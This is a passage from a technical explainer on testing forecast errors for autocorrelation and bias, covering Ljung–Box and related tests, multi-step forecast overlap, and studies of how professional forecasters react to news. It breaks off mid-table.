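Negative autocorrelation at lag 1 often means that the forecaster has reacted to noise. If a series is a constant level plus white noise u(t) with variance σ², and she forecasts each value to equal the last, her error is u(t) − u(t−1). This error has variance 2σ² and lag-1 covariance −σ², so its lag-1 autocorrelation is −0.5. Saylor Academy's *ARIMA and Seasonal ARIMA Models* describes the same effect as over-differencing, which means subtracting consecutive values once too often before fitting a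 model.

If each shock lasts exactly one extra step, the lag-1 autocorrelation must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Lancaster University's *Linear models for stationary time series* gives it as −θ/(1 + θ²), where θ is the weight on the previous shock. The forecaster's lag-1 value of 0.60 is above the limit, though her interval of 0.44 to 0.76 includes 0.5. Her lag-2 value of 0.36 is better evidence against a one-step effect, because such a process has no autocorrelation at lag 2.

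### How many terms the pattern needs

Her errors are correlated at five lags or more, but this doesn't mean that a correction needs five terms. The partial autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between e(t) and e(t−k) after removing the effect of the errors in between. At lag 1 nothing lies in between, so it equals r(1). At lag 2 it is

[r(2) − r(1)²] / [1 − r(1)²]

In the running example, the partial autocorrelation at lag 2 is (0.36 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0. Once she knows yesterday's error, the error from two days ago doesn't help her predict today's. The partial autocorrelations at lags 3, 4 and 5 are also within 0.01 of zero, so she needs only one coefficient, on the last error.

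If r(2) had been 0.50, the formula would have given 0.14/0.64 = 0.22, just outside the ±0.196 band, which also applies here. She would then have had some reason to consider a second term.

In general, according to *ACF PACF Table* from Southern Methodist University, an autoregressive process of order p has an ACF that tails off and a partial ACF that stops after lag p. For a moving-average process of order q, the ACF stops after lag q and the partial ACF tails off. If both tail off, the process probably has both autoregressive and moving-average parts.

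### One joint test: Box–Pierce and Ljung–Box

Checking each lag against its own band means running many tests, each of which could give a false alarm. *Residual diagnostics* gives this as the reason for testing a group of autocorrelations together in a single "portmanteau" test. This test measures the evidence against the null hypothesis that the errors are white noise.

Box and Pierce's version from 1970 follows from the bands. Under white noise, √T·r(k) is approximately a standard normal variable at each lag, and the values at different lags are nearly independent. The sum of the squares of h independent standard normal variables has a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. As LibreTexts' *Assessing the Residuals* explains, it follows that

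Q = T [r(1)² + r(2)² + … + r(h)²]

has approximately that distribution, and the forecaster rejects white noise if Q exceeds its critical value. The squares in her sample sum to 0.561 over five lags, so Q = 56.1.

The approximation is poor in samples of ordinary size. *Model Diagnostics* recounts that Greta Ljung and Box found it unsatisfactory in 1978 even for T = 100. The trouble is that r(k) varies less than 1/T implies, because only T − k pairs exist at lag k. Suppose the errors are normal white noise with a known mean of zero. The squared sum of products then averages (T − k)σ⁴, and the squared sum of squares averages T(T + 2)σ⁴. The ratio r(k) is independent of its own denominator in this case, so its variance is exactly the quotient of the two averages:

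(T − k) / [T(T + 2)]

Dividing each r(k)² by this exact variance instead of 1/T gives the Ljung–Box statistic:

Q* = T(T + 2) [r(1)²/(T − 1) + r(2)²/(T − 2) + … + r(h)²/(T − h)]

The five terms in the running example are as follows, with T(T + 2) = 10,200.

| Lag k | r(k) | r(k)² | T − k | Contribution to Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.3600 | 99 | 37.1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.1296 | 98 | 13.5 |
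| 3 | 0.22 | 0.0484 | 97 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.0169 | 96 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 95 | 0.7 |
| Sum | | 0.5613 | | 58.2 |

White noise would give a value of about 5 on average and would exceed 11.07 only 5% of the time. The probability that white noise would give 58 or more is about 3 in 100 billion, so the errors are not white noise.

The Box–Pierce test would have led the analyst to the same conclusion, but the difference between its statistic and the Ljung–Box statistic grows with the number of lags. At 20 lags and T = 100, the Box–Pierce statistic averages only about 17.5 under white noise, but the analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution whose mean is 20. She therefore rejects too seldom and overlooks inadequate models.

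### How many lags to test

A forecaster who tests only a few lags may miss a seasonal pattern, but testing many lags dilutes a strong signal at lag 1. Suppose the errors follow a first-order process with ρ = 0.25 and T = 100, where a correction would lower the MSE by about 6%. A test at the 5% level detects the autocorrelation roughly 70% of the time with one lag, 47% with five, 36% with ten and 18% with 40.

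The recommended number of lags and the software defaults differ a good deal. MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test* suggests about ln(T) lags for T errors, which is about five for 100 errors. Stata, a statistics program, uses 40 by default for a series of that length. The Python package statsmodels had the same default and announced a change to ten lags, or a fifth of the number of observations if that is fewer.

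Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, recommends ten lags for non-seasonal data and two full seasons for seasonal data. He checked these numbers by simulating 10,000 white-noise series at each of four lengths. With ten lags, a nominal 5% test rejected the null hypothesis about 6.5% of the time for series of length T = 50 and about 6% at T = 100. With 20 observations, the results were reasonably good up to about five lags. Patrick Burns had proposed a stricter limit of T/20 lags, because beyond that the p-values are not uniformly distributed. Hyndman replies that only the p-values near the chosen threshold need to be accurate. His R function now limits the number of lags to a fifth of the number of observations.

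The electricity forecaster has daily data with a weekly cycle, so Hyndman's rule gives 14 lags, for which the critical value is 23.68. Her statistic of 58 would be far above that value even if lags 6 to 14 added nothing. In closer cases she should choose the number of lags before she sees the results, since she could otherwise keep trying different numbers until one gave the answer she wanted.

### Subtracting fitted coefficients

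Fitting a model restricts the residual autocorrelations, as in the equation above, and each fitted coefficient adds one restriction. In the first-order case, the variances of the residual autocorrelations sum to (h − 1)/T over many lags instead of h/T, so the statistic averages h − 1 for a correct model. For a model with p autoregressive and q moving-average coefficients, the test should use h − p − q degrees of freedom. *Model Diagnostics* uses six lags to test the residuals of a first-order model of a colour measurement from an industrial process. The statistic is 0.28, which gives a p-value of 0.998 under a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom.

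The constant in the model does not reduce the Ljung-Box test's degrees of freedom. In a 2014 article, Hyndman subtracted every estimated parameter from the number of lags, but he later found that Ljung and Box had left out the constant, and he changed his textbook. Estimating the mean shifts each autocorrelation by only about 1/T, which is small compared with the sampling variation of 1/√T. With ten lags and one autoregressive coefficient, wrongly counting the constant lowers the critical value from 16.92 to 15.51, so the analyst rejects slightly too often.

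For models outside this family, the right number to subtract is often unclear. Hyndman's function subtracts nothing for them, and researchers have proposed separate critical values for neural networks. Genuine forecast errors, unlike residuals, need no subtraction, so the electricity forecaster's five degrees of freedom are correct. In statsmodels the subtraction is zero unless the user sets it, so an analyst who passes in residuals from a fitted model and forgets the setting will reject too rarely.

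### Tests for regressions

The older Durbin–Watson statistic, from 1950, compares neighbouring residuals directly:

d = Σ (e(t) − e(t−1))² / Σ e(t)²

Expanding the square in the numerator of d gives nearly twice the sum of squares minus twice the sum of products, so d ≈ 2(1 − r(1)). It is near 2 without autocorrelation, near 0 with strong positive autocorrelation and near 4 with strong negative autocorrelation. For r(1) = 0.60, d is about 0.8. In the ten-day example, d calculated from the deviations is 73/106 = 0.69, and the approximation gives 0.70. The exact critical value depends on the regression's predictors, so published tables give a lower and an upper bound, and a result between them is inconclusive.

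The statistic covers only lag 1. MathWorks adds that it is invalid when the regression includes past values of the outcome. Again, fitting a coefficient on the previous outcome pushes the residuals' lag-1 autocorrelation towards zero, so the statistic can stay close to 2 even when the errors are autocorrelated.

The Breusch–Godfrey test, which Trevor Breusch and Leslie Godfrey developed separately in 1978, remains valid when the predictors include lagged outcomes. The analyst fits the regression, then regresses its residuals on all the original predictors and the residuals from the previous p periods. Including the original predictors accounts for any autocorrelation that the first fit has already absorbed. If the errors are not autocorrelated, the second regression's R² times its number of observations approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom.

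With only a constant as a predictor and p = 1, the second regression in the running example would have R² = 0.36 and 99 observations. The statistic is 99 × 0.36 = 35.6, which is above the 5% critical value of 3.84. Hyndman's function uses this test by default for regressions and Ljung–Box for everything else.

### Significance is not size

A test measures how confidently the forecaster can rule out white noise, but the value of a correction depends on ρ², the share of the MSE that it can remove. A test can therefore reject white noise with high confidence even when a correction would remove little of the MSE.

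Suppose an analyst has 50,000 errors with r(1) = 0.02. This is 4.5 standard errors from zero, and the Ljung–Box statistic at one lag is 20, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. But correcting the forecasts for this autocorrelation would lower the MSE by only 0.02² = 0.04%, from 25 to 24.99. Hyndman remarks that with enough data we should expect any model to fail the test, and that the only question is whether a better model is available.

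In a smaller sample, OTexts finds a Ljung–Box p-value of 0.042 for the residuals of a regression model of US consumption, which have a significant autocorrelation at lag 7. The data are quarterly, so lag 7 is not a seasonal lag. OTexts concludes that the autocorrelation is too small and at too long a lag to noticeably affect the forecasts.

Short series have the opposite problem. The table's third column gives the reduction in MSE from correcting an autocorrelation exactly at the edge of the band. The last column gives the true autocorrelation that a lag-1 test would detect 80% of the time, about 2.8/√T.

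| Errors T | Band | Gain at the edge of the band | ρ detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.438 | 19% | 0.63 |
| 100 | ±0.196 | 3.8% | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | ±0.062 | 0.38% | 0.09 |
| 50,000 | ±0.009 | 0.008% | 0.013 |

With 20 errors, the test would detect a true autocorrelation of 0.3 only about a quarter of the time, even though correcting for it would reduce the MSE by 9%. A non-significant result from so few errors is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are efficient. Reporting the estimate with an interval is more informative than reporting only whether it is significant. For example, an interval from −0.1 to 0.7 is consistent with both no autocorrelation and a strong one.

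A long series of errors that passes the test may still be predictable in ways that autocorrelation does not measure. For example, each error may depend on products of past shocks.

### Changing variance

The 1/√T formula assumes that the size of one error is unrelated to the size of the next. When large errors cluster, the product e(t)e(t−1) is occasionally very large, and r(1) varies more than the formula predicts. In the ARCH process from the previous section, with α = 0.5 and normal draws, the errors have no autocorrelation, but the average of e(t)²e(t−1)² is 5σ⁴ instead of σ⁴. In a long record, the standard deviation of r(1) is therefore √5 times the formula's value, and r(1) falls outside the ordinary band about 38% of the time instead of 5%.

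She can replace 1/√T with a standard error that allows for this:

√[Σ d(t)²d(t−1)²] / Σ d(t)²

where d(t) is the deviation of e(t) from the mean. For the ten-day example it is √983/106 = 0.30, close to the usual 0.32. A much larger value than 1/√T would be a reason to distrust the ordinary band. The Ljung–Box test has the same weakness because it uses the same variances. MathWorks' *Residual Diagnostics* recommends a separate check for changing variance. A simple one is to compute the ACF of the squared errors.

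### Many series at once

Suppose the electricity company forecasts demand at 1,000 substations and tests each record of 100 errors at the 5% level. Even if the errors were uncorrelated at every substation, about 50 substations would fail the test. The company could require a p-value below 0.05/1,000, which keeps the chance of any false alarm under 5%. But then the lag-1 autocorrelation would have to exceed 0.41, and the company would miss many substations where a correction could remove 10% of the MSE.

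Averaging r(1) across the substations measures the autocorrelation of the forecasts as a group much more precisely. If the errors at different substations were independent, the average would have a standard error of 0.1/√1,000 = 0.003. At this precision the −1/T effect matters, since white noise gives an average of −0.01, three standard errors below zero. But neighbouring substations share the same weather, so their errors are not independent and the real standard error is larger.

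*AZ-whiteness test* (Zambon and Alippi, 2022) offers a test for autocorrelated errors in data from networks of sensors. The test builds on the older idea of counting how often consecutive errors change sign. For a single series, it requires only the sign of each product e(t)e(t−1). If the errors are independent with a median of zero, positive and negative products are equally likely. The number of positive products minus the number of negative ones, divided by the square root of the number of pairs, is then approximately standard normal.

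In the ten-day example, the median is 1.5. The first five errors are above it and the last five are below it, so eight of the nine products are positive and one is negative. The statistic is (8 − 1)/√9 = 2.3, which is above 1.96, but nine pairs are too few for the approximation to be accurate.

The sign test allows the errors to have any distribution, and different distributions at different times, so changing variance does no harm. But the signs contain less information than the errors themselves. For normal errors with ρ = 0.6 and T = 100, the sign statistic would average about 4.1, while r(1) is six standard errors from zero. When autocorrelation is weak, the sign test needs about two and a half times as many observations to have the same power as a test based on r(1).

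Zambon and Alippi extend the test to a network by linking each sensor's error to its own next error and to the simultaneous errors of nearby sensors. They add up the signs over these links, with weights that give time and space equal influence. They can also test either kind of link alone. In simulations with several error distributions, including lopsided and two-peaked ones, the test rejected independent errors close to the intended 5% of the time.

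They then applied it to neural networks that forecast one step ahead. They knew the best possible forecast for the artificial data. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the errors) and the p-values after they shifted each model's errors to a median of zero.

| Forecaster | MAE | p-value, time links only | p-value, time and space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.319 | 0.354 | 0.416 |
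| Gated Graph Network | 0.321 | 0.015 | 0.257 |
| Graph WaveNet | 0.323 | 0.730 | 0.629 |
| Diffusion Convolutional RNN | 0.327 | 0.428 | 0.776 |
| Recurrent network without the graph | 0.384 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The test separates the clearly inferior model from the others but does not rank the others by accuracy. The Gated Graph Network is the most accurate trained model, yet it has the lowest p-value of the three good models on time links.

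The results were quite different on real traffic data, which Zambon and Alippi took from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area and 207 in Los Angeles County. Every model failed the combined test on both datasets, with p-values below 0.001. The mildest result was a p-value of 0.021, for the Gated Graph Network on time links in Los Angeles. Zambon and Alippi take this to mean that the network's errors are more correlated in time than in space, but a larger p-value is weaker evidence of correlation, so the result suggests the opposite.

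These rejections show that the errors were not independent, but they don't show that accuracy could be improved much. The test set was a fifth of the data, which for the Bay Area is about 3.4 million errors. With so many pairs, the time-only test rejects at the 5% level if 50.05% of consecutive errors share a sign instead of 50%. For normal errors this corresponds to an autocorrelation of about 0.002, which is too small to be worth correcting.

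Zambon and Alippi (2026), in *Assessment of Spatio-Temporal Predictors in the Presence of Missing and Heterogeneous Data*, then looked for the source of the correlation. They divided the statistic by its largest possible value, so that it runs from −1 to 1 and they could compare parts of a dataset of different sizes. In the Los Angeles data, all the models had high scores in the same two time intervals, when copies of the last observed value replaced missing sensor readings. About 8% of the data were filled in this way. The average error was not noticeably higher in these intervals, and the one-step errors were less correlated outside them. At least some of the autocorrelation in that dataset therefore comes from the filled-in values, and a better forecasting model would not remove that part.

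The same method revealed a more promising case in forecasts of solar radiation at 487 places in England. The errors were most correlated at dawn and dusk, when they were small in absolute terms but large relative to the available sunlight. Zambon and Alippi point out that the scores do not measure how much accuracy a better model could gain. They also advise using the formal test mainly on the whole dataset, because testing many regions and periods separately produces more false alarms.

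## Errors of forecasts made several steps ahead

Suppose the electricity forecaster also predicts demand four days ahead, every day, and runs the same tests on those errors as on her one-step errors. Even if these forecasts are the best possible, she will find strong autocorrelation at lags 1 to 3, which she can't use to improve them.

### Shared shocks

On Monday a forecaster predicts Friday's demand, and on Tuesday she predicts Saturday's. If an unexpected heatwave arrives on Wednesday, both forecasts miss it and both errors are positive.

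The size of this effect is easiest to work out for a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus an independent shock with mean zero and variance s²:

y(t) = y(t−1) + u(t)

The best forecast at every horizon is then the latest value. Let e₄(t) be the error of the four-step forecast of day t. It contains every shock since the forecast:

e₄(t) = y(t) − y(t−4) = u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2) + u(t−3)

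The next error, e₄(t+1), is the sum of u(t+1), u(t), u(t−1) and u(t−2), so it shares three shocks with e₄(t). Their covariance is 3s² and each has variance 4s², so the autocorrelation at lag 1 is 0.75. Errors two days apart share two shocks and errors three days apart share one, so the autocorrelations at lags 2 and 3 are 0.50 and 0.25. From lag 4 on they are zero.

Other series have different autocorrelations but the same cut-off. If demand follows a first-order autoregressive model with φ = 0.8, the four shocks in the four-step error have weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, and the autocorrelations are 0.71, 0.45 and 0.22, then zero. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, call it well established that the h-step errors of optimal linear forecasts of a stationary series follow a moving-average model with at most h − 1 lags. They derive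 an approximate version for series generated by a nonlinear rule that changes over time.

The cut-off at lag h holds without any linear model. When the forecaster predicts day t + h, she already knows the h-step error for day t. The error of a conditional-mean forecast is uncorrelated with everything known when the forecast was made, so the h-step errors for days t and t + h are uncorrelated.

The Ljung–Box test doesn't allow for the autocorrelation that comes from forecasting several steps ahead. With 100 errors and sample autocorrelations of exactly 0.75, 0.50, 0.25, 0 and 0, its statistic over five lags is 90.5, compared with 58 for the errors of the forecaster's faulty one-step forecasts.

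### Which errors she knows in time

To correct today's four-step forecast, the forecaster would like to know the errors that overlap most with its error, but those errors don't exist yet. In the random-walk case, her position is as follows.

| Day that an earlier four-step forecast refers to | Lag behind the new target | Correlation with the new error | Does she know the error today? |
|---|---|---|---|
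| In three days | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| In two days | 2 | 0.50 | No |
| Tomorrow | 3 | 0.25 | No |
| Today | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Yesterday | 5 | 0 | Yes |

The latest complete h-step error always lies h steps before the new target, so only autocorrelation at lag h or beyond is usable.

Suppose she overlooks this, reads 0.75 off the ACF and adds 0.75 times the latest complete error to each new forecast. The corrected MSE is σ²(1 + b² − 2bρ), where ρ is the correlation at lag 4. That correlation is zero, so her MSE rises by 0.75², or 56%, from 4s² to 6.25s². A test on old data would hide the mistake if her spreadsheet paired each error with the one in the row above, because the same correction would then appear to cut the MSE by 56%.

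The forecaster knows part of the error in yesterday's forecast, because today's shock has arrived. But today's forecast starts from today's value, which already includes that shock.

The errors of imperfect multi-step forecasts can have usable autocorrelation. Suppose the four-step errors have variance 25, of which 16 comes from unavoidable random-walk shocks and 9 from an omitted influence that follows a first-order autoregressive model with coefficient 0.9. The autocorrelations at lags 1 to 5 are then 0.80, 0.61, 0.42, 0.24 and 0.21. The usable value is the 0.24 at lag 4. A correction with b = 0.24 lowers the MSE by about 6%, while one with b = 0.80 would raise it by 27%.

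Wang and Hyndman's method shows how little the overlap helps in predicting errors. Their prediction intervals widen or narrow depending on how often past outcomes fell outside them. They also shift the limits by a forecast of the next h-step error. Half of that forecast comes from a moving-average model with h − 1 lags, fitted to past h-step errors. Such a model can only predict its mean h steps ahead, because the shocks that determine the error have not happened yet. The other half is a regression on predicted errors at shorter horizons, and those predictions are also close to means. The combined forecast should therefore be little more than a running average of recent errors.

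Their results are consistent with this reading. When they fitted the right kind of model to a simulated linear series, the intervals with and without the term mostly overlapped. For daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, the term made the intervals narrower at similar coverage, particularly at longer horizons, probably because the demand forecasts had a bias that changed over time, which a running average can pick up.

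### Testing one horizon at a time

The forecaster should keep a separate error series for each horizon. Errors usually spread out as the horizon grows, so Wang and Hyndman calibrate their intervals separately for each one. The bias can differ too. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter on forecasting under structural change, reports that the forecasts of 2025 inflation by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, were too low at every horizon, and by more at longer ones.

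At long horizons, even optimal forecasts can produce runs of errors in one direction, because the periods they cover overlap. If an optimal forecaster predicts a random walk eight quarters ahead, two errors three quarters apart share five of their eight shocks, and with normal shocks they have the same sign 71% of the time. The newsletter's claim that optimal forecasts from a stable model could not produce such a persistent run is therefore too strong for long horizons.

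Within each series, she should ignore the autocorrelations at lags below h and examine those at lag h and beyond. The ordinary band of ±1.96/√T is too narrow for them. The sample autocorrelation at lag h is an average of products e(t)e(t−h), and neighbouring products also share shocks. If the true autocorrelation is zero from lag h on, the variance of r(k) at those lags is approximately

[1 + 2(ρ(1)² + ρ(2)² + … + ρ(h−1)²)] / T

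In the random-walk case, the bracketed term is 2.75, so with 100 errors the band widens from ±0.196 to ±0.325. An analyst who kept the ordinary band would get a false alarm at lag 4 about 24% of the time. Starting the Ljung–Box sum at lag h doesn't solve the problem, because the test still uses a variance of about 1/T at every lag.

She could instead keep only every fourth error. These errors don't overlap, so the ordinary methods apply, but only 25 remain, so the band is ±0.392. The full series with the wider band therefore gives a more precise test.

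Overlap also affects tests for bias. Because overlapping errors share shocks, the average of 100 four-step errors is as uncertain as the average of 25 independent ones. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of their mean is 1.0, not the 0.5 it would be if all 100 were independent, so a mean error of 1.5 is weak evidence of bias. Regressions have the same problem. *Expectations and the Forward Exchange Rate*, an early paper on currency markets, points out that ordinary least squares gives incorrect tests when weekly data are used to test forecasts made one month ahead.

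The usual remedy is the Newey–West standard error, which adds the covariances of neighbouring errors to the variance. It weights the covariance at lag j by 1 − j/(L + 1), where the analyst chooses the number of lags L. These weights prevent a negative variance estimate, but they also shrink the correction. In the example, the correct standard error of the mean is 1.0, but L = 3 gives 0.83 and L = 12 gives 0.95. Giving the first three lags full weight would yield exactly 1.0 with the true covariances, but it can produce a negative variance with estimated ones.

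*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) regresses actual year-on-year inflation on expected inflation in monthly data and tests whether the intercept is 0 and the slope 1, using Newey–West standard errors with 12 lags. If the expectations look a year ahead, errors from consecutive months share 11 of their 12 months. If the monthly surprises are also independent and equal in variance, Newey–West with 12 lags makes the standard error of the mean error about 17% too small, so borderline rejections are somewhat doubtful.

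The text also describes a slope below 1 as underreaction, but such a slope means that expectations move too much. Underreaction means that expectations move too little, which gives a slope above 1. For example, if inflation moves by 2 points whenever expectations move by 1, the slope is 2.

### Averaging forecasts of the same day

If the forecaster issues predictions for one, two, three and four days ahead, every day eventually has four forecasts. It is tempting to average them and record one error per day. In the random-walk case, that averaged error is

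u(t) + 0.75u(t−1) + 0.50u(t−2) + 0.25u(t−3)

and its autocorrelations are 0.67, 0.37 and 0.13, then zero. They look very much like the 0.60, 0.36 and 0.22 of her one-step errors, although here every forecast is perfect. She would also know yesterday's averaged error in time to use it, which makes the mistake more dangerous. If she added 0.67 times the latest averaged error to her one-step forecasts, their MSE would rise from s² to 1.83s².

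### Revisions of a forecast

A test based on revisions, the changes from one forecast to the next, avoids the overlap. Suppose a forecaster predicts Friday's demand on Monday and updates the prediction on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. If each forecast is the conditional mean, then Tuesday's forecast, averaged over all the news that could arrive in between, equals Monday's. Otherwise she should have already changed her forecast on Monday. A revision is therefore uncorrelated with everything she knew before it, including her earlier revisions.

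The error of Monday's forecast for Friday is the sum of the later revisions to that forecast, counting the final step from Thursday's forecast to the actual value as a revision. If the series is a random walk, each revision equals one day's shock, so successive revisions of one forecast have no shock in common. The errors of four-step forecasts made on consecutive days are correlated because they share some shocks.

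Suppose a forecaster learns on Monday night of news that will raise Friday's demand from 200 to 208, but each day she moves her forecast only half of the remaining distance. Her forecasts from Monday to Thursday are 200, 204, 206 and 207, so her revisions are 4, 2 and 1. Positive correlation between successive revisions is typical of a forecaster who takes in news too slowly. Negative correlation means that the forecaster tends to overshoot and then partly reverse the change.

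Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called forecasts weakly efficient if past revisions predict neither later revisions nor errors. He tested macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts, and in 50 of 51 tests the revisions were positively correlated. An earlier study, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, applied the same idea to about 1,200 adjustments, made from 1978 to 1982, to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to the consensus forecast.

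The test doesn't require actual values, which helps with statistics such as GDP that agencies revise for years. It has little power when each event has only a few forecasts, so Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, pools revisions across events. The pooled revisions are correlated across events because one day's news moves the forecasts of several future days, and the standard errors have to allow for that. The test also can't detect a forecaster who never revises, unless the analyst includes the change from the last forecast to the actual value.

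Revisions also help with correction because they are available immediately. When a forecaster issues a new four-step forecast, the latest four-step error she can calculate is for the forecast she made four days ago, but she already knows how much she has just revised her earlier forecasts.

### How professional forecasters use news

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used revisions to test the average forecast in surveys of economists. They start from a model in which a share λ of forecasters receives no new information in a given quarter. The average forecast F(t) of a future event is then a mixture of the best current forecast, E(t), and last quarter's average:

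F(t) = (1 − λ)E(t) + λF(t−1)

Rearranging gives the predictable part of the average forecast's error:

E(t) − F(t) = [λ/(1 − λ)] × [F(t) − F(t−1)]

They therefore regress the error of the average forecast on its latest revision. The coefficient should be zero if everyone has full information, and λ/(1 − λ) if news spreads slowly. When λ is one half, the coefficient is 1, as for the forecaster who moves halfway, whose first revision of 4 leaves an error of 4. A second model, in which everyone updates constantly but sees only noisy signals, leads to the same regression.

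The working-paper version, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), reports a coefficient of 1.23 (standard error 0.50) for inflation forecasts over the current and next three quarters, taken from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1969 to 2010. When the average forecast rose by 1 percentage point, inflation exceeded the new forecast by 1.23 points on average. This implies that λ is 0.55 and that forecasters get new information every six to seven months. Past inflation, interest rates and oil prices each predicted the errors on their own, but were no longer significant once the regression included the revision. Unemployment still predicted the errors, which the models don't explain.

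Forecasters who dislike revising their forecasts in front of clients would produce the same coefficient. Coibion and Gorodnichenko think this is unlikely to be the main cause, since they find similar results for consumers and for expectations derived from financial markets.

The average forecast can underreact even when each forecaster uses her own information perfectly, because no one sees the average while preparing her forecast. A reader of the published survey sees the average and could correct for the underreaction, though the gain may be small. The working paper cites a calculation by Crowe that adjusting consensus forecasts for their latest revision would have cut their MSE by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

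Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression for individual forecasters as well as for the average forecast. They used 22 series from two surveys with about 40 participants each, a horizon of about a year, and first-release data for the outcomes. The coefficient for the average forecast was positive in 17 series and significant at the 5% level in 9 of them. The pooled coefficient for individuals was negative in 14 series and significant in 8 of them. The table gives some of the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

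| Series | Average forecast | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GDP price inflation | 1.41 (0.21) | 0.18 (0.13) |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 (0.21) | −0.22 (0.07) |
| State and local government consumption | 0.63 (0.34) | −0.43 (0.04) |
| Unemployment | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.34 (0.12) |
| AAA corporate bond rate | −0.01 (0.23) | −0.22 (0.07) |

Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts. Suppose the true news x has variance 1, and each forecaster sees x plus private noise, also with variance 1. The best response is to move the forecast by half of what she sees. If she moves it by 0.75 of what she sees, she is reacting too much to noise, and a regression of her errors on her revisions has a slope of −0.33. The noise cancels out in the average of many forecasters, so the average moves by 0.75x when it should move by x, and the same regression for the average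 has a slope of +0.33. The average should therefore be corrected by moving it further in the direction of its last revision, whereas an individual's forecast should be moved partway back.

Researchers disagree about why individual forecasters overreact. Noise in the reported forecasts would by itself produce a negative slope, since an accidentally high forecast raises the revision and lowers the error. But Bordalo and colleagues still find overreaction when they pair the error at one horizon with the revision at another. They attribute it to a psychological tendency to overweight outcomes that news has made more likely. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, attribute it to forecasters trusting their own information too much. Gemmi and Valchev, in *Biased Surveys*, find that the bias disappears in forecasts made without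 strategic incentives, so they suspect that forecasters exaggerate their differences for strategic reasons.

Recent work suggests that the coefficient for the average forecast may not be stable. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* summarises a 2025 working paper by Frydman and Tabor on US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021. The coefficient is 1.12 (standard error 0.60) in the 1970s but only 0.07 (standard error 0.14) from 1980 to 2019. When they estimate the dates of the changes from the data, it is significantly positive only from 1972 to early 1974. According to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*, Joshua Stillwagon's 2026 paper also finds breaks in data from 1969 to 2016, but the average forecast underreacts only after 1999, and individual forecasters overreact in every period.

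The two analyses disagree about when the average forecast underreacted, which isn't surprising with fewer than 210 overlapping quarterly observations. Both analyses are evidence against treating 1.23 as a constant and applying it to today's forecasts.

The coefficient also seems to depend on the horizon. Alves, Areosa and Carvalho (2026), in *Beating the "pros" with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts*, estimate that rigidity in the US survey rises from near zero for quarters already past to 0.81 for horizons beyond two quarters. Modelling this rigidity cut the MSE by 50% relative to the survey averages in tests that imitate real-time forecasting. At much longer horizons the sign may reverse. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, studied average expectations in 89 countries at horizons of up to ten years and found more overreaction at the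 longer ones. Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025), in *Long-Run Inflation Expectations*, find that professional forecasters' long-run inflation expectations also overreact to news. A correction that moves a two-quarter forecast further in the direction of its last revision could therefore make a five-year forecast worse.

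## Deciding whether to correct, and whether to fix the model instead

The electricity forecaster's 100 one-step errors have a standard deviation of 5 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.60. Suppose they also average 1.5, so her forecasts seem to run slightly low. Before she changes any forecast, she needs to know whether that bias is real and whether a correction would do more good than harm. She also needs to know why the errors are correlated, because repairing the model may work better than correcting its forecasts.

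### Testing a mean when the errors are correlated

If the errors were independent, the standard error of their mean would be 5/√100 = 0.5. A mean of 1.5 would then be three standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about once in 370 records. But in her series high errors tend to follow high errors, so a few long runs can pull the average away from zero.

The correct standard error comes from the variance of a sum, which includes the covariance of every pair of errors. A record of T errors has T − k pairs at lag k, and each pair counts twice. Dividing the total by T² gives

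variance of the mean = (σ²/T) × [1 + 2(1 − 1/T)ρ(1) + 2(1 − 2/T)ρ(2) + …]

For a first-order process and a long record, the bracket is close to (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 4 when φ = 0.6. The standard error is therefore 1.0, and her mean is 1.5 standard errors from zero. Unbiased forecasts would produce a mean at least this far from zero about 13% of the time.

*Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* (Zięba, 2010) expresses the same result as an effective number of observations, T(1 − φ)/(1 + φ). When φ = 0.6, 100 errors contain as much information about the mean as 25 independent ones. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (2019) applies the idea to t-tests on measurements from a single patient.

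*Data Analysis Toolkit #11* (Kirchner, 1996) describes a transformation for regressions that gives the same answer here. Subtracting 0.6 times the previous error from each error leaves the uncorrelated shocks plus 0.4 times the bias. The new series has a mean of about 0.6 and a standard deviation of 4. The ordinary standard error of the mean is 0.4, so the mean is again 1.5 standard errors from zero.

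Her estimate of φ has a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.76. Over that range, the standard error of the mean runs from 0.80 to 1.35, so the mean is always less than two standard errors from zero. If she biases her forecasts on purpose because shortfalls cost more than surpluses, she should compare the mean with her intended bias instead of zero.

### Constant bias, level shift or slow wandering

In a short record, a constant bias is hard to tell from a recent shift in level or from an error that wanders slowly around zero. If the last 20 errors average 3, for example, the cause could be any of the three.

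| Process | Errors before the last 20 | Best adjustment for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias of 3 | Also around 3 | Add 3 |
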